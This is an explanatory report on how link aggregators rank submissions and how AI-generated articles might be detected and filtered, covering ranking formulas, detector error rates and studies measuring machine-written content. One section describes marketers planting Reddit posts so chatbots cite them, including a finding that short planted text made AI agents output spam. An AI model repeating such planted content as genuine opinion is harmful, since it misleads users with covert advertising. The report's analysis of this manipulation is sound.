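# Filtering AI-generated submissions out of link aggregators

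## How a link aggregator picks its front page, and what counts as AI-generated

A link aggregator is a website where users submit links and short texts, and votes decide which ones most visitors see. Reddit, the largest, consists of many thousands of communities, each with its own subject and moderators. Hacker News, owned by the startup investor Y Combinator, covers technology and anything else programmers find interesting. Lobsters is much smaller and covers only computing. Most people on these sites read only the front page, a ranked list of submissions (30 on Hacker News).

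Since 2023, a growing share of submissions has been written by large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can produce a passable blog post in seconds. Many readers do not want these submissions. In July 2026, levkk's *Ask HN: Add flag for AI-generated articles*, a request that Hacker News let users mark such articles, received 1,102 points. dang, a moderator of the site, replied that his sense was that the community mostly doesn't want to read them. A filter would have to remove them between submission and the front page, using whatever information the site has by then. It would also need a definition of "AI-generated", because people on these sites use "AI" to mean at least four different things.

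### From the new queue to the front page

Suppose a programmer wants to share her blog post about a database failure on Hacker News. Anyone can register, so she creates an account and enters a title and the post's address. The link goes into the new queue, which lists every new submission in order of time. If she were presenting a program she had built, she would start the title with "Show HN", and the post would also appear on a separate list of new projects. On Lobsters, she would first need an invitation from a member. Mazurek explains in *Lobste.rs* that even after joining, she could not submit a link to a domain that is new to the site until her account was 70 days old.

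A submission's progress then depends on the people who browse the new queue and on a good deal of luck. In the discussion under dang's *Show HN: Second-Chance Pool*, from 2021, one user recalled that a project called Yayagram had been submitted nearly a dozen times before it got any attention. It then reached first place.

Readers of the queue can upvote a story but not downvote it, since Hacker News has down arrows only for comments. Users with enough karma, roughly their upvotes minus downvotes, can flag a story they think breaks the guidelines or does not belong on the site. Altman (2014), in *An Update on Hacker News*, put the threshold at 30 and added that moderators withdraw the privilege from people who misuse it. Flags push a story down the ranking, and enough of them kill it, which hides it from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead posts. If enough of those users vouch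 for the story, it comes back.

Moderators also promote submissions. Hacker News once tried mixing random new submissions into the front page, but dang called the result "a disaster" because the typical new submission is poor and readers were angry to find it there. The site settled on a second-chance pool instead. Moderators and a few trusted users look through old submissions for good ones that nobody noticed, and software places one of these at intervals on the lower part of the front page. Dang had earlier explained that this guarantees a story a few minutes of attention, after which it rises or sinks on its votes. When asked how much of the front page came from this pool and from reposts that moderators had invited, dang counted 9 of the 30 stories there at that moment. This matters for any filter because people already review some of the front page before most readers see it.

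Lobsters gives its moderators less discretion. According to Mazurek, they can raise or lower a story only by voting like any other user, and the site publishes a log of their actions.

### How votes and age become a rank

Hacker News describes its basic method in its FAQ as dividing points by a power of the time since submission. The version that people usually quote is:

score = (points − 1) / (age in hours + 2)^1.8

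The formula subtracts the one point that every submission starts with. Adding two hours to a story's age prevents a huge score in the first few minutes, and the exponent, which the site's code labels "gravity", sets how fast the story sinks. A story with 10 points after one hour scores 9 / 3^1.8, or about 1.25. It ranks above a story with 100 points after ten hours, which scores 99 / 12^1.8, or about 1.13. A few early votes can outrank many late ones, even though so few votes are weak evidence of quality.

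The published code favours young stories more strongly than that. *How ranking works* (Shirriff, 2013) reproduces the code, which raises (points − 1) to the power 0.8 before dividing. With that exponent the two stories score about 0.80 and 0.45, and the older one would need roughly 205 points to match the younger. In Shirriff's list of front-page scores from one morning in November 2013, 0.80 would have ranked fourth and 0.45 just outside the top ten. The site is busier now, so the same scores would probably rank lower.

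Nobody outside the site knows the current formula exactly. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) compares two releases of the code and notes that the live server may differ from both. The older release had a gravity of 1.4 and no 0.8 exponent. The penalties that multiply the score are a larger unknown. Hacker News lists the kinds in its FAQ (user flags, anti-abuse software, software that demotes overheated discussions, weights on accounts and sites, and moderators' decisions) but gives no values, and says that a story's rank cannot be derived from votes and time alone.

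Shirriff estimated some of the values from outside by collecting the top 60 stories every minute, calculating what each should have scored, and looking for stories that ranked lower than their scores implied. Penalties had pushed down about 20% of the stories on the front page and 38% of those on the second. Links to many popular sites, including GitHub, Medium, YouTube and *The Guardian*, appeared to carry an automatic factor of between 0.25 and 0.8. A factor of 0.4 is equivalent to counting each vote as about a third of a vote. Another penalty applied to stories with more comments than votes once they reached 40 comments, and one article fell from fifth place to 22nd when it reached that number. These figures are 13 years old and the values have surely changed, but in 2021 dang confirmed that the site still gives most large media sites a lower weight by default. A penalty for suspected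 AI text would fit the existing formula as one more factor multiplied into the score.

Reddit's older published "hot" formula, which Miller (2015) analyzes in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, adds the base-10 logarithm of a post's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) to its posting time in seconds divided by 45,000. A post therefore needs ten times the net votes to rank equally with one posted 12.5 hours later.

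Lobsters uses a closely related formula, and because the site's code is open, Raykar (2026) could describe it in full in *How the Lobsters front page works*. Votes count logarithmically, so a tenfold increase makes up for 22 hours of age whether it is from 1 vote to 10 or from 10 to 100, and early votes dominate here too. Upvotes on comments count for half a vote each, up to a limit, and a flag acts as a downvote. Each story also carries tags from a fixed list, and a tag can add or subtract up to 10 units, where one unit equals 22 hours of age. Authors who submit their own work get a quarter of a unit, a head start of five and a half hours. Raykar concluded that a single user's participation can be worth a lot.

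### The text is on someone else's server

None of these calculations involves reading the article. Hacker News publishes its records through a public API, and the record of a link consists of a title, an address, the name of the submitting account, a time, a score and the comments. For stories, the text field is for posts that users write on the site itself, such as questions to the community. Anyone can use the account name to look up when the account was created, its karma and everything it has posted.

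A well-known example is the April 2007 submission in which Dropbox's founder introduced his company. Its record contains the title "My YC app: Dropbox - Throw away your USB drive", a score of 111 points, a comment count of 71 and a URL. The URL leads to a screencast (a recorded demonstration), so a program that followed it would have found hardly any prose to analyze.

To judge the programmer's database article, Hacker News would have to fetch the page from her server, separate the article from menus and advertisements, and pass the result to a detector, which is software that estimates how much of a text, if any, a language model wrote. Each step can fail. The site allows links to paywalled articles if a workaround exists, and it accepts videos and PDFs. An author can also change a page after submitting it. The title is little help because Hacker News asks submitters in its guidelines to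 keep the original unless it is misleading or clickbait, and a title has too few words to show much about who wrote the article.

This gap separates filters that fetch and read the text from those that use metadata signals. These signals are evidence other than the wording, such as the age of the account, the history of the domain, and the pattern of votes. The site already has much of this evidence when a link is submitted.

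### Four things that people call AI

*Show HN: How much of Hacker News is AI?* (2026), by a user called beekthos, counted titles containing the word "AI". Several readers assumed it measured articles written by AI, and one objected that the two "are completely different things". That objection is correct, and two further categories add to the confusion.

A reader who is tired of AI as a subject can hide most articles about it by filtering titles with a word list. Because this filter selects by topic, it would remove a researcher's own account of her AI experiments and let through a machine-written essay on medieval bridges.

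AI-generated text is text whose wording a large language model (LLM) mostly produced, whatever the subject. Usually, the model has expanded a short instruction into an article. *Proposal* (2026), in which a Lobsters user asked for a new reason to flag submissions, defines the offence as "having an LLM expand a prompt into a larger artifact". This definition depends on who chose the words, so it can include accurate articles and exclude worthless ones. A detector doesn't measure accuracy or worth either. Readers still have reasons to care about the wording. One commenter in levkk's thread, who reviews many such documents at work, complained that when he finds a mistake in a generated text, he cannot tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to notice the model's misunderstanding.

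A story about AI can also be AI-generated. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf sorted leading stories from February 2026 by topic, then ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector. One story, "AI is not a coworker, it's an exoskeleton", was about AI and was also flagged as AI-generated.

AI-edited text is a person's draft that a model has revised. The edits can range from a few corrected commas to a rewrite of every sentence, so researchers measure how much the model changed. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use an edit ratio, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer version. If a model replaces 30 words of a 100-word paragraph, the ratio is 0.3. Untouched human text has a ratio of 0, and the researchers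 assign fully generated text a ratio of 1.

*MixDetect* (2026) estimates separately how widely and how deeply a model has edited a text, because light changes throughout can produce the same total as heavy changes in a few places. An aggregator never sees the draft, so it can only guess the ratio from the finished text, which is hard when the ratio is low. Shan and colleagues found that measurable features of style separate edited text from generated text, but are much worse at separating edited text from human text.

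Where to draw the line between AI-edited and AI-generated text is a choice. If a model replaces 70% of the words in a person's draft, most of the wording is the model's, but the argument and its order may still be the author's. Under the definitions here, the text is AI-edited because a person drafted it, though a reader who sees only the result may reasonably disagree.

The remaining category is software built with AI. "Vibe coding" is programmers' term for having a model write a program and accepting the code with little or no reading. Many Show HN posts present such programs. The program and the prose about it are separate. A person can write a careful account of a vibe-coded tool, and a model can write the documentation for a program that someone coded by hand. The Handmade Network, a community of programmers, regulates the two separately. The rules it announced in September (Handmade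 Network, 2026) ban AI prose altogether but accept AI-assisted code in most of the community if the author has read it and discloses the help. On Lobsters, the categories have become confused. *Proposal* complains that members tag anything a model helped produce as "vibecoding" or flag it as spam, which puzzles people who see no advertising in it.

A detector that analyzes prose can target AI-generated articles and, with less confidence, AI-edited ones. It can't help a reader who wants fewer stories about AI, and it can't determine who wrote a program, which requires inspecting the code or relying on an honest author. What follows focuses on AI-generated text and treats AI-edited text as a disputed borderline case. Hacker News bans both in comments, but as of July 2026 it had no such rule for linked articles.

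### Counting a detector's mistakes

A typical detector returns a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the site has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as AI-generated. Every threshold produces some mistakes. Take 1,000 invented submissions, of which 100 really are AI-generated:

| | Marked as AI-generated | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 90 | 10 | 100 |
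| Human-written | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all submissions that are AI-generated, here 10% (100 of 1,000). The false positive rate is the share of human-written submissions that the detector marks as AI-generated, here 2% (18 of 900). The false negative rate is the share of AI-generated submissions that it misses, here 10% (10 of 100). Precision is the share of marked submissions that are AI-generated, here about 83% (90 of 108).

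People often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a marked article is innocent. In the table the false positive rate is 2%, yet 18 of the 108 marked articles, or 17%, came from human writers. The two numbers differ because they divide by different totals, and the gap depends on the base rate:

precision = base rate × (1 − false negative rate) / [base rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

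If the base rate falls to 2%, the same detector will catch 18 of the 20 generated texts among 1,000 submissions and wrongly mark about 20 of the 980 human ones. Precision drops to 48%, so a moderator who removed every marked article would be wrong slightly more often than right. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to an aggregator until someone has estimated how much of its feed is machine-written.

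Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. A stricter setting might mark only 4 human texts in the table instead of 18, but catch only 70 generated ones instead of 90. Precision would rise to about 95%, and the false negative rate would triple to 30%. The better setting depends on what the site does with marked submissions, since a wrong label harms an author less than a wrong removal.

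Shirriff's article about penalties reached the Hacker News front page, but within minutes a penalty factor of 0.2 pushed it off. Without the penalty it would have been in fifth place. He later learned that a different kind of detector had triggered by mistake: software meant to detect voting rings, which are groups of users who agree to upvote one another's links.

The table also doesn't show the dispute over edited text, because every submission must go into one of its two rows. Suppose that 12 of the 18 wrongly marked articles were human drafts that a model had reworded. A site that objects to AI-edited text would count those 12 as correctly marked, which would raise the detector's precision from 83% to 94%.

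## Why machine-written submissions get through

Link aggregators rely on voters to sort good submissions from bad. For most of these sites' history, the effort of producing something to submit helped voters by discouraging most people who had little to say. Language models removed that deterrent and increased the rewards for submitting in bulk. Voters also examine articles much less closely than one might assume.

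### Writing became cheap and reading did not

A decade ago, writing a 1,500-word article for Hacker News might take an evening, and a reader needed about six minutes to judge it. A language model produces an article of that length in under a minute, but the reader still needs six minutes or longer, because fluent prose no longer suggests that the author knows the subject.

Submitting an article is worthwhile when the chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the time it takes. Suppose an author thinks a place on the front page is worth 20 hours of work. If the article takes four hours to write, the author needs a 20% chance of getting there. If it takes five minutes of prompting, a chance of about 0.4% is enough. These numbers are invented, but any large reduction in the time required will make many submissions worth trying even when they are unlikely to succeed.

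Hacker News users reached the same diagnosis around the start of March 2026, when the moderator Daniel Gackle (dang) asked them what to do about Show HN posts for generated projects. He wrote that many of these offered little more than generated code and a generated readme. A user called maxbond replied that the work of making a project used to keep submissions to a number the community could handle. Another, jgraham, pointed out that a working program once implied weeks or months spent on a problem, so its author probably had something to teach. Now checking whether a project is interesting takes more effort than generating one that looks interesting. In jgraham's view, art forums have an easier time because their members mostly value the skill that goes into a picture and can at least agree on a policy, whereas most Hacker News readers judge software by what it does.

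### What a submitter gains

The most obvious reward is traffic. Columbia Journalism Review cites figures from the analytics company Chartbeat showing that page views from Reddit to about 700 American news publishers rose by 88% between January 2023 and August 2024. Anyone with a website can compete for the same visitors. A blogger can show them advertisements, and a software company can turn some of them into customers. A freelancer or job-seeker can use an article that thousands of programmers have read as a credential, and all of these rewards are available whether a person or a machine wrote the article.

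A failed submission does little harm to the person who posted it. An article that attracts no votes drops out of sight, and hardly anyone remembers who submitted it. Trying again also often works. Eric Gilbert, who taught a course on online communities, heard his students complain that links they had shared on Reddit failed, only to succeed later when somebody else posted them. He checked and found, Nieman Lab reported, that 52% of the links that reached Reddit's front page had been posted at least once before by a different user. That will discourage a person who has spent a month on one article, but it gives a person who can generate a new one every morning a reason to keep submitting.

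Many submitters simply want to show people something they made with a model's help. Dang said he doesn't exclude generated projects partly because some of them are good and he sees nothing wrong with more people being able to create and share things.

### Too few readers for the new queue

Someone has to look at new submissions before they can rise or sink, and few people do. For *Consumers and Curators* (2017), Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recruited 309 Reddit users who agreed to install a browser extension that logged every click, page load and vote they made while signed in to the site, from August 2015 to July 2016. The participants changed the order of posts on only 3% of page loads. They chose "new" 68% of those times, or on about 2% of all page loads. This figure probably misses anyone who went straight to a bookmarked new queue, and a few heavy users may have skewed it. Even so,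 a small minority seems to do the first sorting for everyone else.

Much of what is submitted therefore gets little or no attention. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, examined every post submitted to Reddit in August 2014 and found that roughly 52% ended with no more than the one point they started with. (The match with Gilbert's percentage is a coincidence.) This was long before language models could write a passable article, so the shortage of readers is an old problem that machine-written text has made worse.

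The strain is easiest to measure on Show HN. Cnops (2026), in *Is Show HN Dead?*, gathered three years of data after his own project dropped quickly off the category's first page. In January 2026 people submitted about 4,800 Show HN posts, about 155 a day, which made up 15.2% of all stories on the site. Of these, 37.2% stayed at exactly one point, meaning nobody but the submitter upvoted them, compared with 26.2% of other stories. In early 2023, at the start of the period, Show HN posts had done better than other stories. Cnops estimated that during the busiest hours, daytime in the United States, a new post stayed on the first page of Show HN for about 2.9 hours. The average post drew 3.1 comments.

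In the March discussion, a user asked why ordinary voting was failing, and whether good Show HN posts were getting lost because there were too many for people to process. Dang answered that he believed this was the reason. Another user, adampunk, could recall only about a dozen such projects on the front page in the previous week, which seemed manageable. A user called d--b replied that the excess was in the queue, where the latest 30 Show HN posts had all arrived within two hours. So voters were keeping most of the posts off the front page, but largely by not looking at them, which meant careful projects were passed over along with careless ones.

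Cnops counted posts regardless of who or what wrote them, so his figures measure crowding, not the share of machine-written text. When adampunk looked at the queue, only two of the projects seemed to be AI-generated, and the number of "scam blog posts" stood out.

### Counting the flood

A second count also showed growth in Show HN posts. In September 2025, a programmer named Mike Judge asked where all the extra software was if AI made developers so productive. Santo writes in *The shovelware cometh* that this question seemed compelling until Pete Goldsmith counted Show HN posts in early 2026 and found that the monthly number had more than doubled in a year. Santo thinks even this is an underestimate, since many people promote projects without the label.

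Yet total submissions to Hacker News have hardly grown. A count at mahl.me puts them at about 940 a day in May 2026, compared with about 800 a day a decade earlier. Cnops's figures broadly agree, implying roughly 1,000 a day in January. Talk of a flood is compatible with a rise of less than 18% in ten years, because a doubling of Show HN from a low level adds only about 80 posts a day.

The count also hides growth because it leaves out posts that flags or the site's software have killed. Those are the posts one would expect to multiply if people were submitting more junk. Suppose the site killed 10% of submissions in 2016 and kills 30% now. The true number of submissions would then have risen by half, from about 890 to 1,340 a day, while the visible number rose from 800 to 940. Nobody outside the site knows the real percentages. But moderators, users who flag, and filters are partly responsible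 for the flat line, so it is poor evidence that people are submitting no more than they used to.

Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products and users vote on them, shows what a count looks like when the rejected entries stay in it. According to hunted.space's *Product Hunt Pulse*, which tracks every launch, the yearly numbers ran as follows:

| Year | Launches | Launches per day | Share the site featured |
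|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41,433 | 114 | 37% |
| 2024 | 43,027 | 118 | 17% |
| 2025 | 82,669 | 226 | 6% |
| 2026, to 21 October | 171,238 | 582 | 4% |

The daily rate of launches on Product Hunt has grown about fivefold since 2023. The count at mahl.me shows a roughly 17-fold increase, but hunted.space's totals match that figure only if the comparison starts in 2014, Product Hunt's first full year, when people launched about 33 products a day. Most of the recent rise came in 2025 and 2026. That timing fits tools that build whole programs better than tools that write prose, which were already common in 2023. Messina announced a new record in June 2026 in *1,100 products launched in a single 24 hour period*, and the first reply called it the inevitable result of vibe coding. The record has since passed 1,300 launches in a day.

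Product Hunt promotes "featured" products to its front page, and their number has fallen from about 42 a day in 2023 to 22 a day in 2026. Anyone who counted only those would conclude that the site was shrinking. The contrast between a booming Product Hunt and a flat Hacker News therefore depends partly on what each count includes.

### Voting without reading

People who vote have often not opened the article. Glenski and her colleagues used their extension to record what each participant clicked before voting. The participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 30,421 of them, or 73%, they had viewed neither the content nor the comments first.

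About 31% of the participants who voted looked at the post first for less than a fifth of their votes, and about 17% did so for at least four-fifths. The researchers found no correlation between how much people voted and how often they skipped the reading, though they had expected frequent voters to skip it more because opening every post takes effort.

The 73% figure may be too high for articles. The participants were volunteers, and much of what they clicked on was pictures, which people can sometimes judge from a small preview. Some voters had presumably read an article elsewhere before seeing it on Reddit. Nobody has logged Hacker News readers in the same way, and the data are ten years old. But even if the true figure for articles were half as large, more than a third of votes would still be based on a title.

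Voting on titles alone explains much of how generated text gets through. If anything gives a machine-written article away, it is the wording of the body, which a voter who stops at the title never sees. The title may be good, since a model can propose twenty in a few seconds and the submitter can pick the best. If everyone voted on titles alone and generated articles had titles as attractive as the others, they would make up the same share of the front page as of the new queue. Real voters do better because some of them read the article. Later readers can also flag a story or complain about it in the comments, but by then it has already reached its audience.

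A post's position in the list adds to the advantage. In the Reddit logs, a participant was about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth, so a post that rises early gets more chances to collect votes, including from people who judge by the title.

### The weight of the first vote

People also copy one another. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomized experiment on a news aggregation site that the researchers could not name. Highly rated comments may go on to receive more upvotes just because they are good, so the researchers assigned votes at random to separate the effect of earlier votes from that of quality.

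Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* describes an experiment that covered 101,281 new comments between December 2010 and May 2011. The researchers gave 4,049 of them an upvote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 a downvote, and left the rest alone. A comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to get another upvote from the next voter, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect. In his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) wrote that some people followed a negative rating and others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out.

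Front pages consist of submissions rather than comments, and Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran the corresponding experiment on Reddit posts in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked the newest post every two minutes and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, with any vote cast after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. Across 93,019 posts, a single upvote raised the final score by 11% on average, and a single downvote lowered it by 5%. The upvote also made a post about 25% more likely to reach 2,000 points.

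The results for comments disagree with the earlier study. On Reddit, an upvote did not reliably raise a comment's average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%. The results differ possibly because the first experiment's site listed comments by time, so a vote could work only by changing people's opinions. On Reddit, a vote also moves the item up or down the page, which changes how many people see it. The averages are also imprecise because a few extremely popular posts dominate them. For posts, though, several statistical tests gave results in the same direction.

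An 11% gain is modest, but the first vote probably matters more on Hacker News, where the ranking formula gives a story a score of zero until another account votes for it. A friend or a second account can supply that vote. Demand for false votes is evidently large on Reddit, which removes nearly 2 million of them a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026).

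### Posts planted for chatbots to repeat

A newer kind of submitter barely needs votes, because the posts are aimed at chatbots. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini draw on Reddit when they answer questions, and their makers, OpenAI and Google's parent company Alphabet, have deals with Reddit for its content. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that marketers now plant posts and comments there in the hope that a chatbot will repeat them as genuine opinion (republished in The Star as *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI*). Marketers call this generative engine optimization, or GEO, after search engine optimization.

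Reddit attracts spammers because AI search products often cite it. In May 2026, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products cited Reddit more than any other site, including Wikipedia, according to data that the marketing software company Semrush compiled for The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*

GEO has also changed what spam looks like. Advertisers who want clicks have to include a link, so moderators learned to look for links with tracking codes. But getting a chatbot to recommend a brand may only require mentioning the brand's name in a sentence. The Verge describes a member of a skincare community who asked whether anyone had tried a certain spray. Primary-Taro4254 replied that they hadn't, but had been using a similar spray from another company and really liked it. The account had also praised the second spray in other threads, some of them about unrelated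 products. In other cases, a vague question, such as how people track their skincare routine, attracts many replies that mention apps. Many of the opening questions resemble the ones people type into chatbots.

It is often unclear whether a model wrote these posts. The Verge could not establish whether Primary-Taro4254 was an employee, a marketing agency or a bot. A moderator of a weight-loss community told the magazine that he sees more and more posts he believes are AI-generated, but a person can also write a covert advertisement in two minutes. The trade extends beyond cosmetics. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reported in June 2026 that, according to moderators of a biohacking community, sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there for chatbots to pick up.

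The evidence that planting content for AI tools works is mixed. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that 13 words on a site such as Reddit could make AI agents produce spam or scam content "pretty consistently", one of the researchers told 404 Media. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes another study, in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect. An invented concept has no competing sources, unlike a real product in a crowded market, so the success may be the less typical result.

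OtterlyAI, a company that tracks how often chatbots mention brands, ran its own trial by creating four Reddit communities and filling them with 240 posts and artificial engagement over 60 days. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) reports that chatbots cited the communities 474 times, an average of about two citations per post. Reddit then removed all four communities for content manipulation, and the posts and citations disappeared with them. Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM sells similar services, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day, and that Reddit had already taken some of them down. Her solution is to keep posting at regular intervals so that chatbots always have something new to cite. This requires a constant supply of text, which language models can produce cheaply.

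EMARKETER's *Are marketers seeking AI citations ruining Reddit?* reports that an agency called Just Reddit charges from $2,500 a month for 35 to 100 brand mentions, or about $25 to $71 each at the starting rate. Since the words cost almost nothing to generate, most of that presumably pays for accounts that can post without attracting suspicion, and for knowing where to post. A filter that checks only the front page would miss much of this material, because a comment deep in an old thread can serve the client's purpose as long as nobody deletes it.

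It is uncertain how long the incentive will last. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Promptwatch, another company that tracks chatbots' sources, measured a drop in Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers, from 3.83% between mid-July and early August 2026 to 0.52% by mid-August. Promptwatch could not rule out a fault in its data collection. Over the same period, citations of Reddit fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and by 31% in its AI Mode.

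## How much of the feed is machine-written

Estimating how many submissions a language model wrote requires running the texts through a detector, and hardly anyone has done this for Hacker News. Researchers have done more of this work on Reddit. The largest samples of articles come from the web as a whole, but most of those articles never reach an aggregator.

### 140 stories from Hacker News

lcamtuf took the top five stories for each day of February 2026, 140 in all, and ran them through Pangram. He then read every story that the detector had flagged. The flags made sense to him, and he thought Pangram had, if anything, missed a couple of machine-written stories. He shows the result as a chart and gives no total in words, and nobody supplied one in the Hacker News discussion, which a reader app called frontpage reproduces. The figures he does spell out concern topics. Only three days that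 month had no news about language models in the top five, and on 5 February AI arguably took all five places.

A total would have been imprecise anyway. If Pangram had flagged 14 of the 140 stories, or 10%, the true flagged share could still be anywhere from about 6% to 16% because of chance. The sample also contains only the stories that got the most attention, so it can't show what is in the new queue. And lcamtuf knew the detector's result before he read each flagged story, so his agreement is weaker evidence than a blind reading would be.

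Some people in the discussion distrusted the detector. One user, CharlesW, thought lcamtuf had drastically oversold its reliability. Another, est, had tried it on some of his own AI-generated articles, and it rated them 100% human. He attributed this to having written the structure and core idea himself first. If many submitters work that way, the test undercounted AI-generated submissions.

A better measurement would be cheap. When beekthos posted his count of titles containing "AI", bklosky guessed that language models had written more than 20% of the blogs linked on the site and suggested running them through Pangram. Another user, smokel, calculated that checking 2,000 articles of 2,000 words each would cost either $200 or $2,000. If about 10% of articles were flagged, a random sample of that size would measure the share to within about 1.3 percentage points. Beekthos put the idea on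 his to-do list but said he wanted to be careful about publicly flagging people's posts. He could avoid doing so by publishing only the total.

### Why the word "AI" in a title is no help

Beekthos measured how many new Hacker News titles mention AI, which doesn't show how many submissions are machine-written. His program looks for "AI" as a separate word, so it counts "AI-powered" but not "OpenAI". It found the word in 14.4% of new titles in 2026, up from 10.9% in 2025. With a wider vocabulary that includes "LLM", "GPT" and the names of models and companies, the 2026 figure rises to 21.9%.

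The monthly share first passed 1% in October 2016, six years before ChatGPT. No language model could write a passable article then, so those titles came from people writing about AI.

Today the share of submissions with "AI" in the title could be close to the share written by AI or far from it, and we can't determine which by counting titles. Suppose models write 10% of all articles, whatever the subject. Of 1,000 submissions, 144 will have "AI" in the title, and about 14 of those will be machine-written. A filter that removed every title containing "AI" would therefore delete about 130 human-written articles and miss about 86 of the 100 machine-written ones. In practice, people who write about AI probably use it more than others do, which would make the filter somewhat more accurate, but nobody has measured by how much.

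### Comments and posts on Reddit

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025), the largest academic study of Reddit, collected everything posted in 51 popular communities from January 2022 to December 2024, the years when chatbots first became popular. It kept only texts of at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, because detectors do badly on short ones. This left 9.0 million comments and 2.1 million submissions. The study scored these with Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector that measures how closely a text follows a language model's own word choices, and counted a text as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 0.99.

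The researchers call machine-generated text "marginally present" overall. For each type of community, they report the highest share of comments that the detector marked in any month:

| Type of community | Highest share of comments marked | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 6.3% | r/askscience, July 2023 |
| Social support | 7.7% | r/malefashionadvice, July 2023 |
| Discussion | 1.3% | r/politics, September 2023 |
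| Identity | 8.5% | r/teenagers, February 2023 |
| Chit-chat | 3.1% | r/funny, May 2023 |

The share was much lower in typical months. On average, no more than about 2% of users posted any marked comments in a given period, and between 10% and 40% of those users' comments were marked. If these users commented about as often as everyone else, marked comments made up less than 1% of all comments.

The estimate doubled when the researchers lowered the detector's threshold from 0.99 to 0.95, so it is closer to a minimum than a best guess. The highest peak, in r/teenagers, is also the least convincing, because the detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT existed. Many of these were repetitive and had no punctuation. The researchers suspect that older text-generating programs wrote them, but false alarms on teenagers' repetitive jokes would look much the same.

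Comments marked as machine-written generally scored at least as high as the others. The researchers made 102 comparisons, each covering one community in one month with at least 50 comments of each kind. In 76 they found no consistent difference. The machine-written comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one (r/worldnews, June 2023). Ten of the 25 came from a relationship advice forum, where a randomly chosen machine-written comment outscored a randomly chosen human one about 28 percentage points more often than the reverse.

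Nothing in the results suggests that voters were filtering out machine-written comments, but the results don't prove that readers prefer machine prose. The marked comments were longer, averaging 339 words against 265 in the support communities, and people may reward longer advice. Seven of the 26 differences also come from r/teenagers, some of them from months before ChatGPT was released.

Those peaks and scores are all for comments. For posts, La Cava and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues, who ran a trained detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-generated. The first 11 of those 31 months came before ChatGPT's release, so the share in the later months was presumably higher.

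### A rise that is only relative

The more recent *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) seems at first to have found very little machine-written text. Ibrahim and Zaki examined whether people had stopped asking strangers for advice. Post counts had held steady in communities such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, but machine-written posts might have replaced human ones. To check, they compared these communities with hobby communities such as r/knitting, before ChatGPT (2021–22) and well after it (2024–25), using 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments.

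The study estimated the share of machine-written posts from each community's average Fast-DetectGPT score, without labelling individual posts. The average changed by 0.053 points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. To convert that difference into a share of posts, the researchers had four language models write posts to match real ones and measured how far above the human average each model's posts scored. Posts by GPT-4o scored 2.48 points higher, so a difference of 0.053 corresponds to 0.053 / 2.48, or about 2.1% of posts. Posts by GLM-5.2, the hardest of the four to detect, scored only 1.56 points higher, which gives 3.4%.

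This design cancels out any constant bias in the detector, including its tendency to flag some groups of human writers too often, but it also cancels out any machine text that both groups have in common. If the machine-written share had risen from zero to 10% in the knitting community and from zero to 12% in the legal one, the method would report 2%. Ibrahim and Zaki say they cannot give an absolute share. They also left out deleted and removed posts, so anything that moderators had caught is missing.

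The detectors showed no comparable rise in the comments, but they might have missed one. Fast-DetectGPT could barely distinguish human comments from comments written by three of the four models. A second detector, Binoculars, reliably recognized comments from two of the four.

### What people scroll past

In April 2026, Pangram released a browser extension that scans posts as users scroll past them, and asked users to share the results. PPC Land reports that by early July the company had collected 1,002,627 different posts of at least 50 words from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. Reddit had the lowest share of AI-generated text of the five, at 4.4%.

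That average combines replies and top-level posts, which have very different rates. Replies made up 72% of the Reddit text that the extension scanned, and Pangram judged 98.1% of them to be human-written. It judged 11.6% of top-level posts to be AI-generated. Top-level posts tend to be longer, and longer posts are more often AI-generated, but after adjusting for length, Pangram found that a top-level post was still 5.25 times as likely as a reply to be AI-generated. An aggregator that measured posts and replies together would badly underestimate the AI-generated share of the posts it ranks.

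Medium and Substack matter here too, because they host many of the articles that people submit to aggregators. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives Pangram's shares of fully AI-generated posts by length:

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
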